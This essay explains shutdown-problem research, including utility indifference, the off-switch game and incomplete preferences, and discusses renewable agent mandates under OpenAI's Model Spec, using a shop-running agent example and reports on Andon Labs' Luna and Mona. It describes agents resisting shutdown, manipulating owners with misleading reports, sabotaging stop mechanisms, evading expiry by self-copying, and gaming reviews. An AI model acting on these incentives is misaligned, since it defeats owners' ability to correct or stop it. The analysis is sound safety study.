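The oldest of these designs makes the agent indifferent to being stopped. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI that people don't fully trust and a person with a finger on a detonator in case it misbehaves. The detonator alone gives little protection, because a clever AI would go after the detonator or the person. Armstrong asks what would change if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

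Soares and colleagues work this out in a three-step model. The agent acts, learns whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, then acts again. It has two *utility functions*, which are rules that score outcomes. One, called N here, scores normal work, and the other, S, scores shutting down properly. The obvious design uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does.

That design works only if the two scores match. Suppose the shop agent expects a score of 10,000 if the shop stays open. If an orderly closure scores 5,000, the agent loses 5,000 whenever the owner decides to close, so it has a reason to hide the estate agent's letters. If an orderly closure scores 15,000, it has a reason to insult customers until she closes the shop. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general, and point out that the second could be very dangerous because an agent might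 deliberately do harm to get someone to press the button. Setting the closure score at exactly 10,000 would help only until the shop's prospects changed. If a hotel placed a large standing order for bread, the agent would expect more than 10,000 from staying open and would again have a reason to prevent closure.

They therefore add a correction that moves with the agent's prospects:

score if the owner lets the shop run = N

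score if she closes it = S + f

f = (average N if she lets it run) − (average S if she closes it)

The agent calculates both averages for each action it could take before it learns her decision. If it expects 10,000 from staying open and an orderly closure scores 1, f is 9,999, so the agent expects 10,000 whatever she decides. If the hotel's order raises the expected profit to 14,000, f rises to 13,999. The agent will not give up any expected profit to change the chance that she closes.

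When the owner's notice arrives, the agent closes the shop properly. By then it can no longer change f, so the agent can raise its score only through S. Before the notice, it behaves exactly like an agent that is sure no notice will ever come. This makes it a poor planner if the owner has been hinting that she will close. Suppose Christmas stock would bring in 800 if the shop stayed open and lose 500 if it closed, and there is a 90% chance that she will close. An ordinary manager would expect to lose 370 on the order and wouldn't place it. The indifferent agent would place it, because it counts only the cases in which the shop stays open.

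For the same reason, the agent won't spend anything on keeping the owner able to stop it. Suppose it hires a second agent to do the purchasing, and can save a penny by choosing one that ignores closing notices. It will choose that one, which would go on buying bread after the owner closed the shop. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept any loss in the quality of a later shutdown, however large, for any gain in normal work, however small. If the inbox that receives the owner's notices broke down, the agent would have no reason to pay to fix it. This is a serious defect for a job with no end date, because over the years the agent will replace most of the shop's original software and suppliers.

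*Simplifying Corrigibility*, a later reply, argues that corrigibility doesn't have to include making sure that other agents and successors are corrigible too, and that changing the main agent's end goals is a better way to ensure that. In the shop, the owner would have to include "hire only helpers that obey me" in the job. Similarly, OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires an agent that delegates work to make sure its helpers respect requests to stop.

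The correction also gives the agent an odd incentive to arrange its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss, where N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average N without shutdown is 10. Since f makes shutdown worth the same as that average, the agent now expects 10 before the toss, and it builds the arm. The shop agent could do the same with Christmas by arranging for the owner to receive a hopeless forecast if December went badly, so that she kept the shop open only if it went well.

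Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might remove the incentive to build the arm. They see no such easy way to make the agent look after its own stop mechanism, because they designed the correction to make the agent indifferent between running and being shut down. They also warn that S is hard to write, since an agent that has started putting up a building can't safely drop the heavy machinery the moment somebody presses a button. The same problem arises in the data centre, where the servers still need cooling during the handover.

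### Treating the owner's decision as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that has a reason to want its owner to decide whether to switch it off. The agent tries to do what is good for her but isn't sure what that is. She knows more about it, though she can't write it all down, so her decision to switch the agent off gives it evidence about what is good for her.

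Suppose the agent is considering keeping the shop open through the winter. It thinks there is an 80% chance that this would be worth +10 to the owner and a 20% chance that it would be worth −20, perhaps because she is worn out and hasn't said so. The agent can go ahead in a way she can't stop, propose the plan and let her stop it, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the plan is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the agent proposes the plan first, the owner will allow it when it is good for her and stop it when it is bad, so the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The agent does better by leaving her in charge, even though it thinks its plan is probably right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational owner is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the plan could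 turn out either good or bad for her. They compare this to the theorem that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average.

This holds only if the owner's choice is connected to what is good for her. If she decided by tossing a coin, proposing the plan would be worth only half of 4, and the agent would do better to go ahead. The agent could therefore guard itself against power cuts while leaving the owner's switch alone.

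Before the owner gives any notice of closing, the off-switch agent brings her its plans and leaves her able to refuse them. When she says the shop will close, the agent concludes that staying open was probably bad for her, and it closes only because it believes she is right.

Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the plan is good or bad. The agent's choice then depends on how likely it thinks the plan is to be bad.

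| Chance the plan is bad for the owner | Go ahead without her | Defer to an owner who never errs | Defer to an owner who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 2% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.78 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Deferring to an owner who never errs is always at least as good as overriding her, but if she errs one time in ten, the agent should override her once it estimates that the chance of its plan being bad is below about 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler doesn't know when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

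They derive a general formula for an agent whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v:

gain from deferring = v × r − |m| × c

Here r measures how strongly, on average, the owner's decision responds to the plan's real value, and c is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. The agent gains by deferring when it is very uncertain and she is responsive, but not when it is confident and she often overrules it for no good reason. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reaches a similar result in a 2025 version of the model in which the owner signals her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

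An indefinite assignment may gradually remove that uncertainty. After ten winters the agent will know a lot about winter trade, while the owner will still sometimes misread a spreadsheet. On the numbers above, an agent that deferred to her in its first year might override her in its tenth. This decline in deference isn't inevitable, because the agent is trying to learn what is good for *her*, and that changes. She may fall ill or want to move to Spain, and the agent can't learn this from any amount of experience with coffee sales. How long it keeps deferring depends on whether its designers make it treat her wishes as something it must keep learning about.

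Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants defers more but is worth less to the owner. The loss is steeper when the agent has more actions to choose from, and a shop agent chooses among thousands of products and prices. Both papers also leave out an important feature of a shop: the owner and the agent deal with each other repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a single decision and assume that the owner's use of the switch is the agent's only source of information. They note that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and only then decide whether to stop.

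Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty about values. In their example, programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct any mistakes by telling it that they are unhappy. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfied people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by turning it off. It is uncertain only about how to reach the goal, which its programmers described wrongly, so their objections can't change the goal itself.

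The off-switch agent has a similar structure. Its goal of running the shop can be revoked, but its goal of doing what is good for the owner is unconditional, and it treats her orders as evidence of what is good for her. If it became certain that closing would be bad for her, it would have a reason to keep the shop open against her orders.

### Having no preference about how long the job lasts

In response to the theorems he proved in *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between a short run and a long one. As Thorstad restates the central theorem, an agent that meets six conditions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. Thornley's agent has neither preference, so it avoids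 both results.

The agent has preferences between runs of the same length. It would rather make 1,000 than 950 in ten days in the shop, and would rather make 3,000 than 2,950 in thirty days. But it has no preference between making 1,000 in ten days and making 3,000 in thirty.

Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them, as the utility-indifference agent is. If an agent were indifferent between 1,000 in ten days and 3,000 in thirty, and also between 1,000 in ten days and 2,950 in thirty, then to be consistent it would also have to be indifferent between 3,000 and 2,950 in thirty days, which would make it useless as a shopkeeper. Someone with no preference between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician can still prefer a higher salary as a doctor to a lower one, even if the slightly higher salary doesn't make them prefer medicine to music.

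Suppose the owner is thinking of closing the shop. If the agent does nothing, there is a 90% chance that the shop closes in ten days and a 10% chance that it runs for thirty. For 50, the agent could commission a flattering market report that would reverse these chances. An agent that maximised expected profit would buy the report, because it raises expected profit from 1,200 to 2,750. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of time the shop might stay open. If the shop closes in ten days, the agent makes 950 with the report and 1,000 without it. If the shop runs for thirty, the agent makes 2,950 with the report and 3,000 without it. Thornley's agent doesn't buy the report because it would be worse off in both cases.

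Once the owner gives ten days' notice, the agent has only ten-day runs to compare, and it does best by selling down the stock. Before the notice, the rule against options that are worse at every length does not settle many choices. Christmas stock loses money if the shop closes in November and makes money if it doesn't, so neither ordering it nor leaving it is worse at every length. Thornley's later work adds a rule that the agent maximises expected value but ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. A designer could have the agent give equal weight to closing before and after Christmas. With the earlier figures of 800 gained and 500 lost, the stock would be worth 150 on average, so the agent would order it. The agent could plan for next year, but it would gain nothing by making the shop more likely to stay open until then.

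This agent resists bribery, sabotage and expensive persuasion, but the argument assumes that each of these costs something. Suppose two versions of the monthly accounts take equal effort to write, and one makes the owner less likely to close. Neither version is worse at any length, so the agent has no reason either to choose the misleading one or to avoid it. It also has no more reason than the indifferent agent to maintain its stop mechanism. Repairing the inbox that receives the owner's notices would cost 5 at every length and bring in nothing. Thornley's definition of the problem doesn't require such repairs, although Soares and colleagues asked for them.

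The agent may also perform worse. If a server failure counts as the end of a run, the agent won't pay 50 to prevent one, for the same reason that it wouldn't buy the report. The owner would have to look after the server herself or make its upkeep part of the job. More generally, Thorstad argues that technical strategies for the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make models perform worse, and that researchers should establish how much agents resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept that loss.

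He also observes that some natural responses to the theorem reject a different condition. Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Many human employees care about both. A manager who would love to keep the shop open may still refuse to hide the owner's letter because she objects to hiding letters. An agent like this could prefer a long run to a short one and still leave the decision to the owner. Its designers would have to get it to recognise forms of interference they hadn't thought of, such as putting the best month first in an accurate set of accounts to sway the owner.

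## The view that endless work can be done in renewable terms

Instead of asking an agent to run the shop until further notice, the owner could give it a renewable mandate that lapses on 30 November. The shop would still have no end date, but each assignment would have one. People who favour renewable mandates hope to get most of the benefit of an endless assignment without giving any agent a goal that extends past the end of the month.

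A series of short-sighted agents might run the shop badly. Control engineers have long worked on a closely related problem, because chemical plants and oil refineries run for years under software that plans only a short way ahead.

### Planning a short way ahead, again and again

In *rolling-horizon* planning, which engineers call model predictive control, a controller measures the present state of the system it controls and uses a model of how that system responds to work out the best sequence of actions for the next N steps. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and makes a new N-step plan from the new state. A shop agent with a 30-day horizon would plan on Monday for the next thirty days and on Tuesday for the thirty days from then, so it would never reach the end of a plan.

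Each time, the controller looks for the plan with the best total:

profit on day 1 + profit on day 2 + … + profit on day N + V(state of the shop after day N)

V is the *terminal value*, which stands for everything that happens after the horizon. If the engineers set V to zero, the controller assigns no value to whatever is left at the end of the plan.

The terminal value matters most for spending that pays off slowly. Suppose refitting the shop costs 1,000 and adds 20 a day to profit, so it pays for itself in 50 days. A 30-day planner with V = 0 counts only 600 of extra profit and refuses, while a 90-day planner counts 1,800 and accepts. Replanning every morning doesn't help the 30-day planner, because it compares the same 600 with the same 1,000 each time and will never refit the shop.

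Suppose the owner credits the agent with 400 for handing over a refitted shop. The 30-day planner then counts 1,000 in return for the refit, enough to break even, and any larger credit puts it ahead. The credit doesn't have to be accurate to lead to the right decision here. If the refit lasts five years, it will bring in another 35,900 after day 30, and any credit between 400 and 35,900 would work. But a careless credit can cause waste. If the owner credited every refit at its full cost, the agent could replace the counter every month without showing a loss.

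### When short plans are good enough

Short plans can work well even with no terminal value. In *Dissipativity and optimal control*, Grüne (2021) describes an investor who puts x into a company and gets back 5x^0.34 one period later. The investor spends some of the return and reinvests the rest to maximize the total logarithm of spending, which makes extra money count for more in lean periods. The best constant level of investment is about 2.23. For any fixed number of periods, the best plan moves close to that level, stays near it, and spends everything at the end. Grüne plots plans of between 5 and 19 periods, and the longer ones are away from 2.23 for no more time than the shorter ones.

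This is the *turnpike property*, named after an American word for a highway. A driver on a long trip makes a detour to reach the highway, stays on it for most of the journey and leaves it near the destination. More exactly, the property means that for any given distance from the best steady state, an optimal plan spends at most a fixed number of steps further away than that, however long the plan is.

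A rolling-horizon investor never comes to the end of the highway, because each new plan moves the end one period further off. Grüne's formula gives these results for an investor who replans every period with V = 0:

| Periods in each plan | Amount the investor settles on keeping invested | Spending per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 (the minimum) | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 4.22 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.34 |
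| Best steady arrangement | 2.23 | 4.34 |

Each of these plans ends with the investor spending all the money. This ruins an investor who looks one period ahead, but one who looks two periods ahead still gets about 97% of the best possible spending.

Short plans do well here because the investor has a best routine and loses by leaving it. The formal version of this condition is *strict dissipativity*. Roughly, a system can beat its best routine for a while only by using up something it has stored, and time away from the routine always wastes some of that store. For instance, a shop can beat its usual monthly profit by selling stock without replacing it. If a shop that starts from its best routine has at most 5,000 to draw on, and each day away from the routine wastes at least 100, no optimal plan spends more than fifty days away, whether it covers three months or thirty years. Grüne's proof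 also depends on a limit to how much the starting point can affect the total, which exists if the system can reach its best state from anywhere with a bounded loss.

Researchers have used the theory to derive guarantees about repeated short plans. *Stability and performance in transient average constrained economic MPC without terminal constraints* (Rosenfelder, Köhler and Allgöwer, 2019) combines the turnpike property with conditions on how well the controller can steer the system to derive bounds on performance. *Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC?* (Faulwasser and Zanon, 2020) describes a related result: a controller with V = 0 settles near the best steady state if its horizon is long enough, and settles closer as the horizon grows.

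Faulwasser and Zanon also compare three ways of ending a plan, using a simulated chemical reactor. With V = 0, the reactor ends up slightly off its best state, and their bound on the error shrinks by about a quarter for every step added to the horizon. A controller that must finish every plan exactly at the best state has no lasting error, but it has to plan seven steps ahead to handle every workable starting point. The third controller assigns each chemical left in the tank at the end of the plan a value equal to what a little more of it is worth when the reactor is running at its best. This controller reaches the best state while planning one step ahead.

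With the right prices, a controller may need very little foresight, but somebody still has to find those prices, or at least know what the best state is. Alamir and Pannocchia (2020) try to relax this requirement in *A new formulation of Economic Model Predictive Control without terminal constraint*. Their controller has a short horizon and no condition on where its plans end, a combination they note engineers generally think is impossible. It settles near the best steady state without anyone knowing beforehand what that state is.

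These results suit some indefinite assignments much better than others. A data centre has a best routine, and engineers can model how heat builds up in it. A shop has a looser routine that changes with the seasons. A research programme is supposed to move on from its present state, so there may be no routine to return to. After thirty days it may have half an experiment, which could be worth a great deal or nothing, so it is hard to say how much credit the agent should get. The theorems also assume a controller that knows the correct model of its task and finds the best plan within it. A language-model agent can't be relied on to do either, so the theorems show only what short plans can achieve in principle, and the shop owner would have to find out how close her agent comes to that.

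### Whether the credit brings the long-term goal back

If V were exactly right, an agent that planned one day ahead would make the same decisions as one that planned indefinitely far ahead. A critic could fairly say that this reintroduces the long-term goal. The 400 matters to the agent only because the owner expects the shop to keep trading after November, and an agent that works around obstacles to earn the credit is pursuing something whose benefits will come years later.

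But valuing the shop's future is different from valuing one's own future in charge of it. The agent gets credit for the shop's condition on 30 November, whoever runs it in December. The credit therefore adds nothing to the continuation value, which the argument for resisting dismissal depended on.

Suppose two agents each have a 50% chance of renewal in the last week of November, and December's profit will be 3,000. Either could pay 100 for a flattering report that would raise its chance to 90%. One agent counts only November's profit and the handover credit, so it would lose 100 by commissioning the report. The other counts the profit from every month it is in charge, so it would gain 1,100 on average. Both might still look after the shop well and want the refit.

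An agent that cares only about its term and the credit also has much less reason to resist replacement. The patient agent described earlier, which had no end date, stood to gain 90,900 by removing a 1% daily chance that the owner would replace it. With thirty days left and no concern for profit afterwards, the same agent would gain about 390, and with ninety days left, about 2,900. The credit is therefore useful for safety as well as profit, because it lets the owner choose the 30-day term and still get her refit.

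The separation is less clean when she is thinking of closing. A new counter is worth little in a shop that is about to shut, so she might want to cancel the credit. If she could do that after the agent had finished the work, the agent would lose 400 if she closed and cancelled it, which would give it some reason to talk her out of closing. She can avoid most of this by crediting finished work whatever she decides, and by offering no credit for new work once she has decided to close. This resembles the compensation in the utility-indifference design, but it covers one counter instead of the shop's entire future. She should also keep the agent from setting the credit, because it would gain by overvaluing its own handover.

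### Writing the mandate

OpenAI has published rules for its models that include many of the parts a renewable mandate needs. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) requires an agent to work within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, including how much time and money it may use, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests keeping this in a record with five fields, which the shop owner might fill in like this:

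| Field | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Till, supplier orders, email, one bank account |
| latest_time | 30 November, 6 p.m. |
| max_cost | 8,000 in total spending, whatever the takings |
| tool_constraints | No order above 500; no contract that runs past 30 November without the owner's signature |
| additional_details | Credit of 500 for a finished refit; list of what to hand over |

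As noted earlier, a profitable shop refills its own budget. The max_cost entry addresses this problem because it is worded as a cap on total spending, so each purchase reduces what the shop has left to spend, however much it earns.

The latest_time field is there because of a further rule that every scope "must include a shutdown timer". When the timer runs out, the agent must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope. As with OpenAI's ban on extra goals, neither businesses nor users can waive this rule.

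They can, however, choose any length they like. In OpenAI's example of an agent booking a business trip to London, the agent proposes a budget of $4,000 and promises to finish within 24 hours. A shop owner could enter a date in 2050 and still comply with the letter of the rule. One more sensible approach, which the refit illustrates, is to make the term longer than the payback time of the decisions she wants the agent to make. With no handover credit, an agent on a 90-day term would accept the refit if more than fifty days remained when the idea came up. Otherwise it would leave the refit to the next term, losing up to 1,000 in profit. She also has to consider how much damage an agent could do before she next looks closely, which is a reason to choose a shorter term, and how long each review takes.

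The owner must also decide who can renew the agent's term. Under OpenAI's rules, only the original user or developer can widen a scope. The agent may ask for a wider scope, but it can't exceed the current one just because it thinks the user would benefit. This rule suits an owner who runs one shop. In a large company, the original user might be a manager whose bonus depends on the agent's profits, and the company might want a second signature from someone with no bonus at stake. Whoever signs also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a bank statement or a stock count by the Saturday assistant.

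Under OpenAI's rule, the agent stops if nobody answers. If silence meant "continue", the owner would have an indefinite assignment with occasional chances to cancel it, and the agent might run the shop for years after she had died or lost interest. An agent that wanted to stay in charge would also benefit from her forgetting the date. When silence means "stop", such an agent has to get her attention, and she is less likely to overlook an agent that is asking for something than one that is keeping quiet.

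Stopping can itself be dangerous. If the person who renews the data centre's agent is ill on the day the renewal is due, the servers may overheat. The operator could arrange for an agent that isn't renewed to keep some of its powers, so that it went on cooling the building but couldn't buy equipment or change other systems. Under OpenAI's wording, that caretaker work would need its own scope and timer. It would be simpler to have a thermostat or a night crew ready to take over. OpenAI also tells models to prepare for abrupt shutdowns before they take irreversible steps, for example by backing up the current state and writing down how to reverse what they have done. The same precautions would help whoever takes over at the end of a term.

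OpenAI's scope rules don't cover what the agent may remember from one term to the next. If the owner wiped its notes on 30 November, the next agent wouldn't know which supplier was owed money or that the freezer needed watching. If she kept everything, the next agent might read a plan to get her to renew in January and continue it. She could require a handover file with fixed headings, such as stock, debts, contracts and unfinished repairs, and read it before passing it on. She should also keep the full record for herself, because an agent that could erase its notes at the end of each term could also erase evidence of what it had done. None of this would remove dispositions the model acquired in training, and whether training in short episodes keeps a model's concerns short-term is a separate question.

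Finally, the mandate has to cover the agent's helpers. OpenAI forbids an agent to start sub-agents unless its instructions clearly allow it, and any sub-agents, along with any helpers they use, must work under the same scope. A purchasing agent that the shop's agent starts on 20 November should therefore stop on 30 November too. But a weekly milk order and the bills from a five-year lease will keep arriving after every agent has stopped, which is why the table has an entry about contracts. Without it, an agent with a 30-day mandate could commit the owner for years.

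### Whether the timer rule is current and enforced

The timer rule quoted here comes from the 27 October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI introduced the scope rules on 12 September 2025 and announced a further update of the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026. The summary of the August update covers conversations with teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits. It mentions no change to the timer, but it refers to a few small changes without describing them, so the rule's wording may have changed since.

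A rule about how a model should behave also does not, by itself, turn the model off. OpenAI suggests recording scopes in a fixed format partly so that its platform can check and enforce them. In its account of how it writes the *Model Spec*, though, OpenAI explains that the document describes only the model, and that the whole product has other layers, such as monitoring. The software around a model could therefore keep calling it at seven o'clock even if the model had been told to stop at six.

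OpenAI's public test scores also don't show how often its models obey the timer. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations, on which GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the rules 87% of the time. The conversations are text-only and don't yet cover agents at work, which OpenAI tests internally.

A shop owner can enforce a time limit without relying on the model. She can set the harness to stop calling the model after 30 November, and ask the bank for a password that expires the same day. She would have to do the same for each sub-agent. Neither measure would stop an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere or opened a second account, so both work best if they are in place before the term begins.

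### An agent that wants to be renewed

The renewable view is in trouble if the agent cares about what happens to it on 1 December. Suppose it counts all the profit it will ever earn, has a 90% chance of renewal each month and ignores any discount for delay. Its present term is worth 3,000, but the terms after that are worth another

3,000 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 27,000.

Nine-tenths of what the agent cares about then depends on its getting renewed. The owner has divided the assignment into months, but the agent's goal still extends across them.

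For an agent that wants to stay in the job, the owner's review is one more obstacle to work around. If she judges it by monthly profit, it might stop servicing the freezer, which would save 200 in November but cost 500 in February. An agent that cared about profit indefinitely and was certain to keep its job would service the freezer. So would an agent that cared only about November, if the handover credit covered the freezer's condition. Wanting to stay and having to pass a review together make the neglect attractive.

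Something similar can happen without any agent wanting renewal. If the owner tries several agents and keeps whichever one sends her the best monthly report, she is selecting for good reports. After a few years she may have an agent whose habits are very effective at getting it renewed, even if it has never considered renewal.

She could weaken both effects by making renewal depend less on how the agent performs. For instance, she might give each term to a different company's model and have the outgoing agent write the handover file. But then she could not keep an agent that was good at the job. And an agent that cared about the shop's profit, no matter who earned it, would still have a reason to oppose closing the shop.

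Dividing the assignment into terms weakens the agent's incentives only if its goal ends with the term, so the renewable view doesn't avoid the dispute about held goals. Expiry dates that the owner enforces outside the model provide one protection whatever the agent wants. She has to act for the agent to keep its powers, whereas under an endless assignment she has to act to take them away. An agent that wants to stay must therefore persuade her or get around the enforcement.

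### The last week of the term

A goal that ends with the term causes a different problem. Grüne's investor spends everything in the final period because nothing afterwards counts. A rolling-horizon controller never reaches its final period, but an agent whose mandate ends on a fixed date does. If the mandate ends on 30 November, an agent with thirty days to plan for on 1 November has only two left by the 29th. So engineers' success with repeated short plans doesn't show that fixed terms will work equally well.

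In Grüne's second example, a controller saves effort by neglecting the system near the end of its term. The system's distance from its target doubles at every step unless the controller pushes back, and the controller must keep it between −2 and 2 with as little effort as possible. Towards the end of the best plan, the controller switches off, because the system won't have time to reach the limit. Starting from 0.01, the distance can double seven times without passing 2, so a controller with seven steps left can stop work. The next controller starts at a distance of 1.28 and must immediately push at least 56 times as hard as the first would have needed to in order to hold the system at 0.01. The data centre's agent could similarly turn down the cooling shortly before its mandate lapsed, if the building wouldn't overheat until afterwards.

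These are properties of the best possible plans. A language-model agent might keep to its usual routine until the end because it has learned to do a job properly, or because it hasn't noticed the date. The danger grows if agents get better at finding whatever their instructions reward.

The control engineers' ways of ending a plan suggest two remedies. The owner could require the agent to hand over the shop in a stated condition, with two weeks' stock on the shelves, the bills paid and the freezer working. This is easy to check, but an agent whose freezer fails on the last afternoon can't comply, just as the reactor's controller couldn't get back to an exact state without planning several steps ahead. Or she could put a price on each item, so that a broken freezer cost the agent 300. The agent would then still have the right incentive when the ideal handover was impossible.

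Either approach protects only what is on the list. An agent might improve November's figures by overcharging regular customers who won't complain until January, and their goodwill is hard to measure on the last day. To account for harms that appear later, the owner could hold back part of the agent's score until spring. But then the agent's objective would also cover the winter, and it might try to influence what its successor did.

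Another option is to hide the end date. If the mandate has a one-in-thirty chance of ending each day, the agent always expects thirty more days, so it has no final week to exploit. But it still undervalues everything that comes later. For example, it would refuse the refit without a credit, because thirty expected days at 20 come to only 600, and it might sell the shelves at the start of the term instead of the end. A secret date also conflicts with OpenAI's requirement that the agent and the user share a clear understanding of the scope.

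### Renewal out of habit

In the first month, the owner may read every page of the handover file. By the thirtieth, if nothing has gone wrong, she may confirm the next term without reading the file. In its rules on scope, OpenAI advises against asking for so many trivial confirmations that users get into the habit of approving everything. If she would approve any request, the agent's assignment is effectively indefinite.

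Shorter terms can make this worse. If an agent is overcharging regular customers, a careful review might have an 80% chance of catching it and a hurried one a 5% chance. Assuming the chances are independent, four careful reviews a year will almost certainly catch the overcharging, while twelve hurried ones will miss it more often than not. But quarterly reviews would let it run for up to three months before anyone looked, so the owner might combine long terms with a few surprise checks.

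She could also make renewal harder to do without thinking. The form might have her write down next term's budget and why she still wants the shop open, instead of just clicking "confirm". If she left it blank, the mandate would lapse. She could still copy last month's answers, but she would at least have to state what she wanted, which a standing instruction never requires.

Paying attention isn't enough if the owner has no alternative to renewing. After three years the agent may be the only one who knows how the shop's ordering works, and a data centre may have no one on staff who can run the cooling. To check, the owner could occasionally let the mandate lapse for a day and run the shop herself from the handover file. If she can't, she needs a better file before the next renewal date, because without one she can't really refuse to renew.

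## Agents put in charge of businesses, research and infrastructure

Andon Labs, a start-up, is a real counterpart to the shop owner in these examples. It put an agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco and, in spring 2026, did the same with a café in Stockholm. It also tests agents on simulated businesses, as do researchers at Princeton University. These cases bear on the dispute about long-term goals if the work had no end, or if the agents did something that is hard to explain unless they held such a goal.

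### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs told an agent called Luna to open a shop and turn a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models and had $100,000, internet access and a company credit card, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The lab signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and the shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April. Luna controls its bank account, email, bookkeeping, security cameras, purchasing, prices and staff rota, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

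Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Luna set up job advertisements in five minutes and that about a hundred people applied. It interviewed around twenty of them by video call with its camera off, and turned down physics and computer science students because they had never worked in a shop. It hired two people full time. Other agents help Luna by handling purchasing, customer messages and deliveries. Luna makes the decisions, but Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

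The lab also supervises Luna with a separate program that continually checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts the lab if it breaks a rule. Staff can then step in over the messaging service Slack. According to etailment, they have done so several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the workers themselves paid attention to it.

When the shop opened, Luna said it could make a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely, and they were right. After about five months the shop had taken in roughly $20,000, and its $100,000 had shrunk to just over $60,000. Running the AI had cost another $20,000 or so. A visitor in The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found many candles, four copies of a book about mushrooms and no price tags.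 Luna was charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

Even these figures probably overstate how well the shop is doing. If its revenue went into the same account, it had spent about $60,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI bill ($20,000) account for $57,500 of that, which leaves only about $2,500 for stock, furniture and two full-time wages. Andon Labs must therefore be paying some of the costs from elsewhere, and an ordinary shop without that support would run out of money sooner.

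A worker at the shop managed by Luna, an AI agent, was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for the shop's policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

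Accounts differ on how much of the dismissal was Luna's decision. Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet* says that Luna had given several warnings and offered extra training, while etailment reports 27 late arrivals without a warning. LobsterBlog, a newsletter relaying a report in *TIME*, says that Luna at first recommended only a formal warning, and moved to dismissal after a manager made clear that the lab wanted it. World Journal's *AI管理商店 最後人類員工也被炒了* says that the lab's engineers had to go over the matter repeatedly before Luna treated it as grounds for dismissal. None of these accounts says that Luna proposed the dismissal before people at the lab raised the matter.

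Luna was still excusing lateness in July. When an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, Luna recorded "no issue". If it had been persistently pursuing profit, it would have had good reason to deal with a worker who kept opening late. LobsterBlog attributes this kindness to the model's training. If that is right, a disposition from training outweighed the assigned objective, but it was a disposition to be agreeable, not to keep control of a shop.

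The assignment seems indefinite. Nobody has reported a closing date in Luna's instructions, and the lease only limits how long the shop can stay at its current address without a new agreement. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, but it rents the shop mainly to learn how agents manage businesses. It could therefore end the experiment if it stopped learning anything, even if the shop was doing well.

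Soares claims that being good at long projects goes with wanting things. Luna's losses don't refute this, because Luna wasn't good at running its shop. It forgot its own rules and sold books at nearly twice the usual price, so its behavior is little evidence of what a good AI shopkeeper would want.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs told Mona, the agent at its café, to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the practical details for itself (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Mona hires human baristas, sets the menu and orders supplies. The baristas make the coffee and take instructions from Mona over Slack.

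Mona set the café up well, and it opened in mid-April. When the lab sent Mona the lease, the agent turned it into a list of tasks in order of urgency, including registering a food business and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* also describes some enterprising sales. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes for free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café took in more than $4,000 in its first fourteen days.

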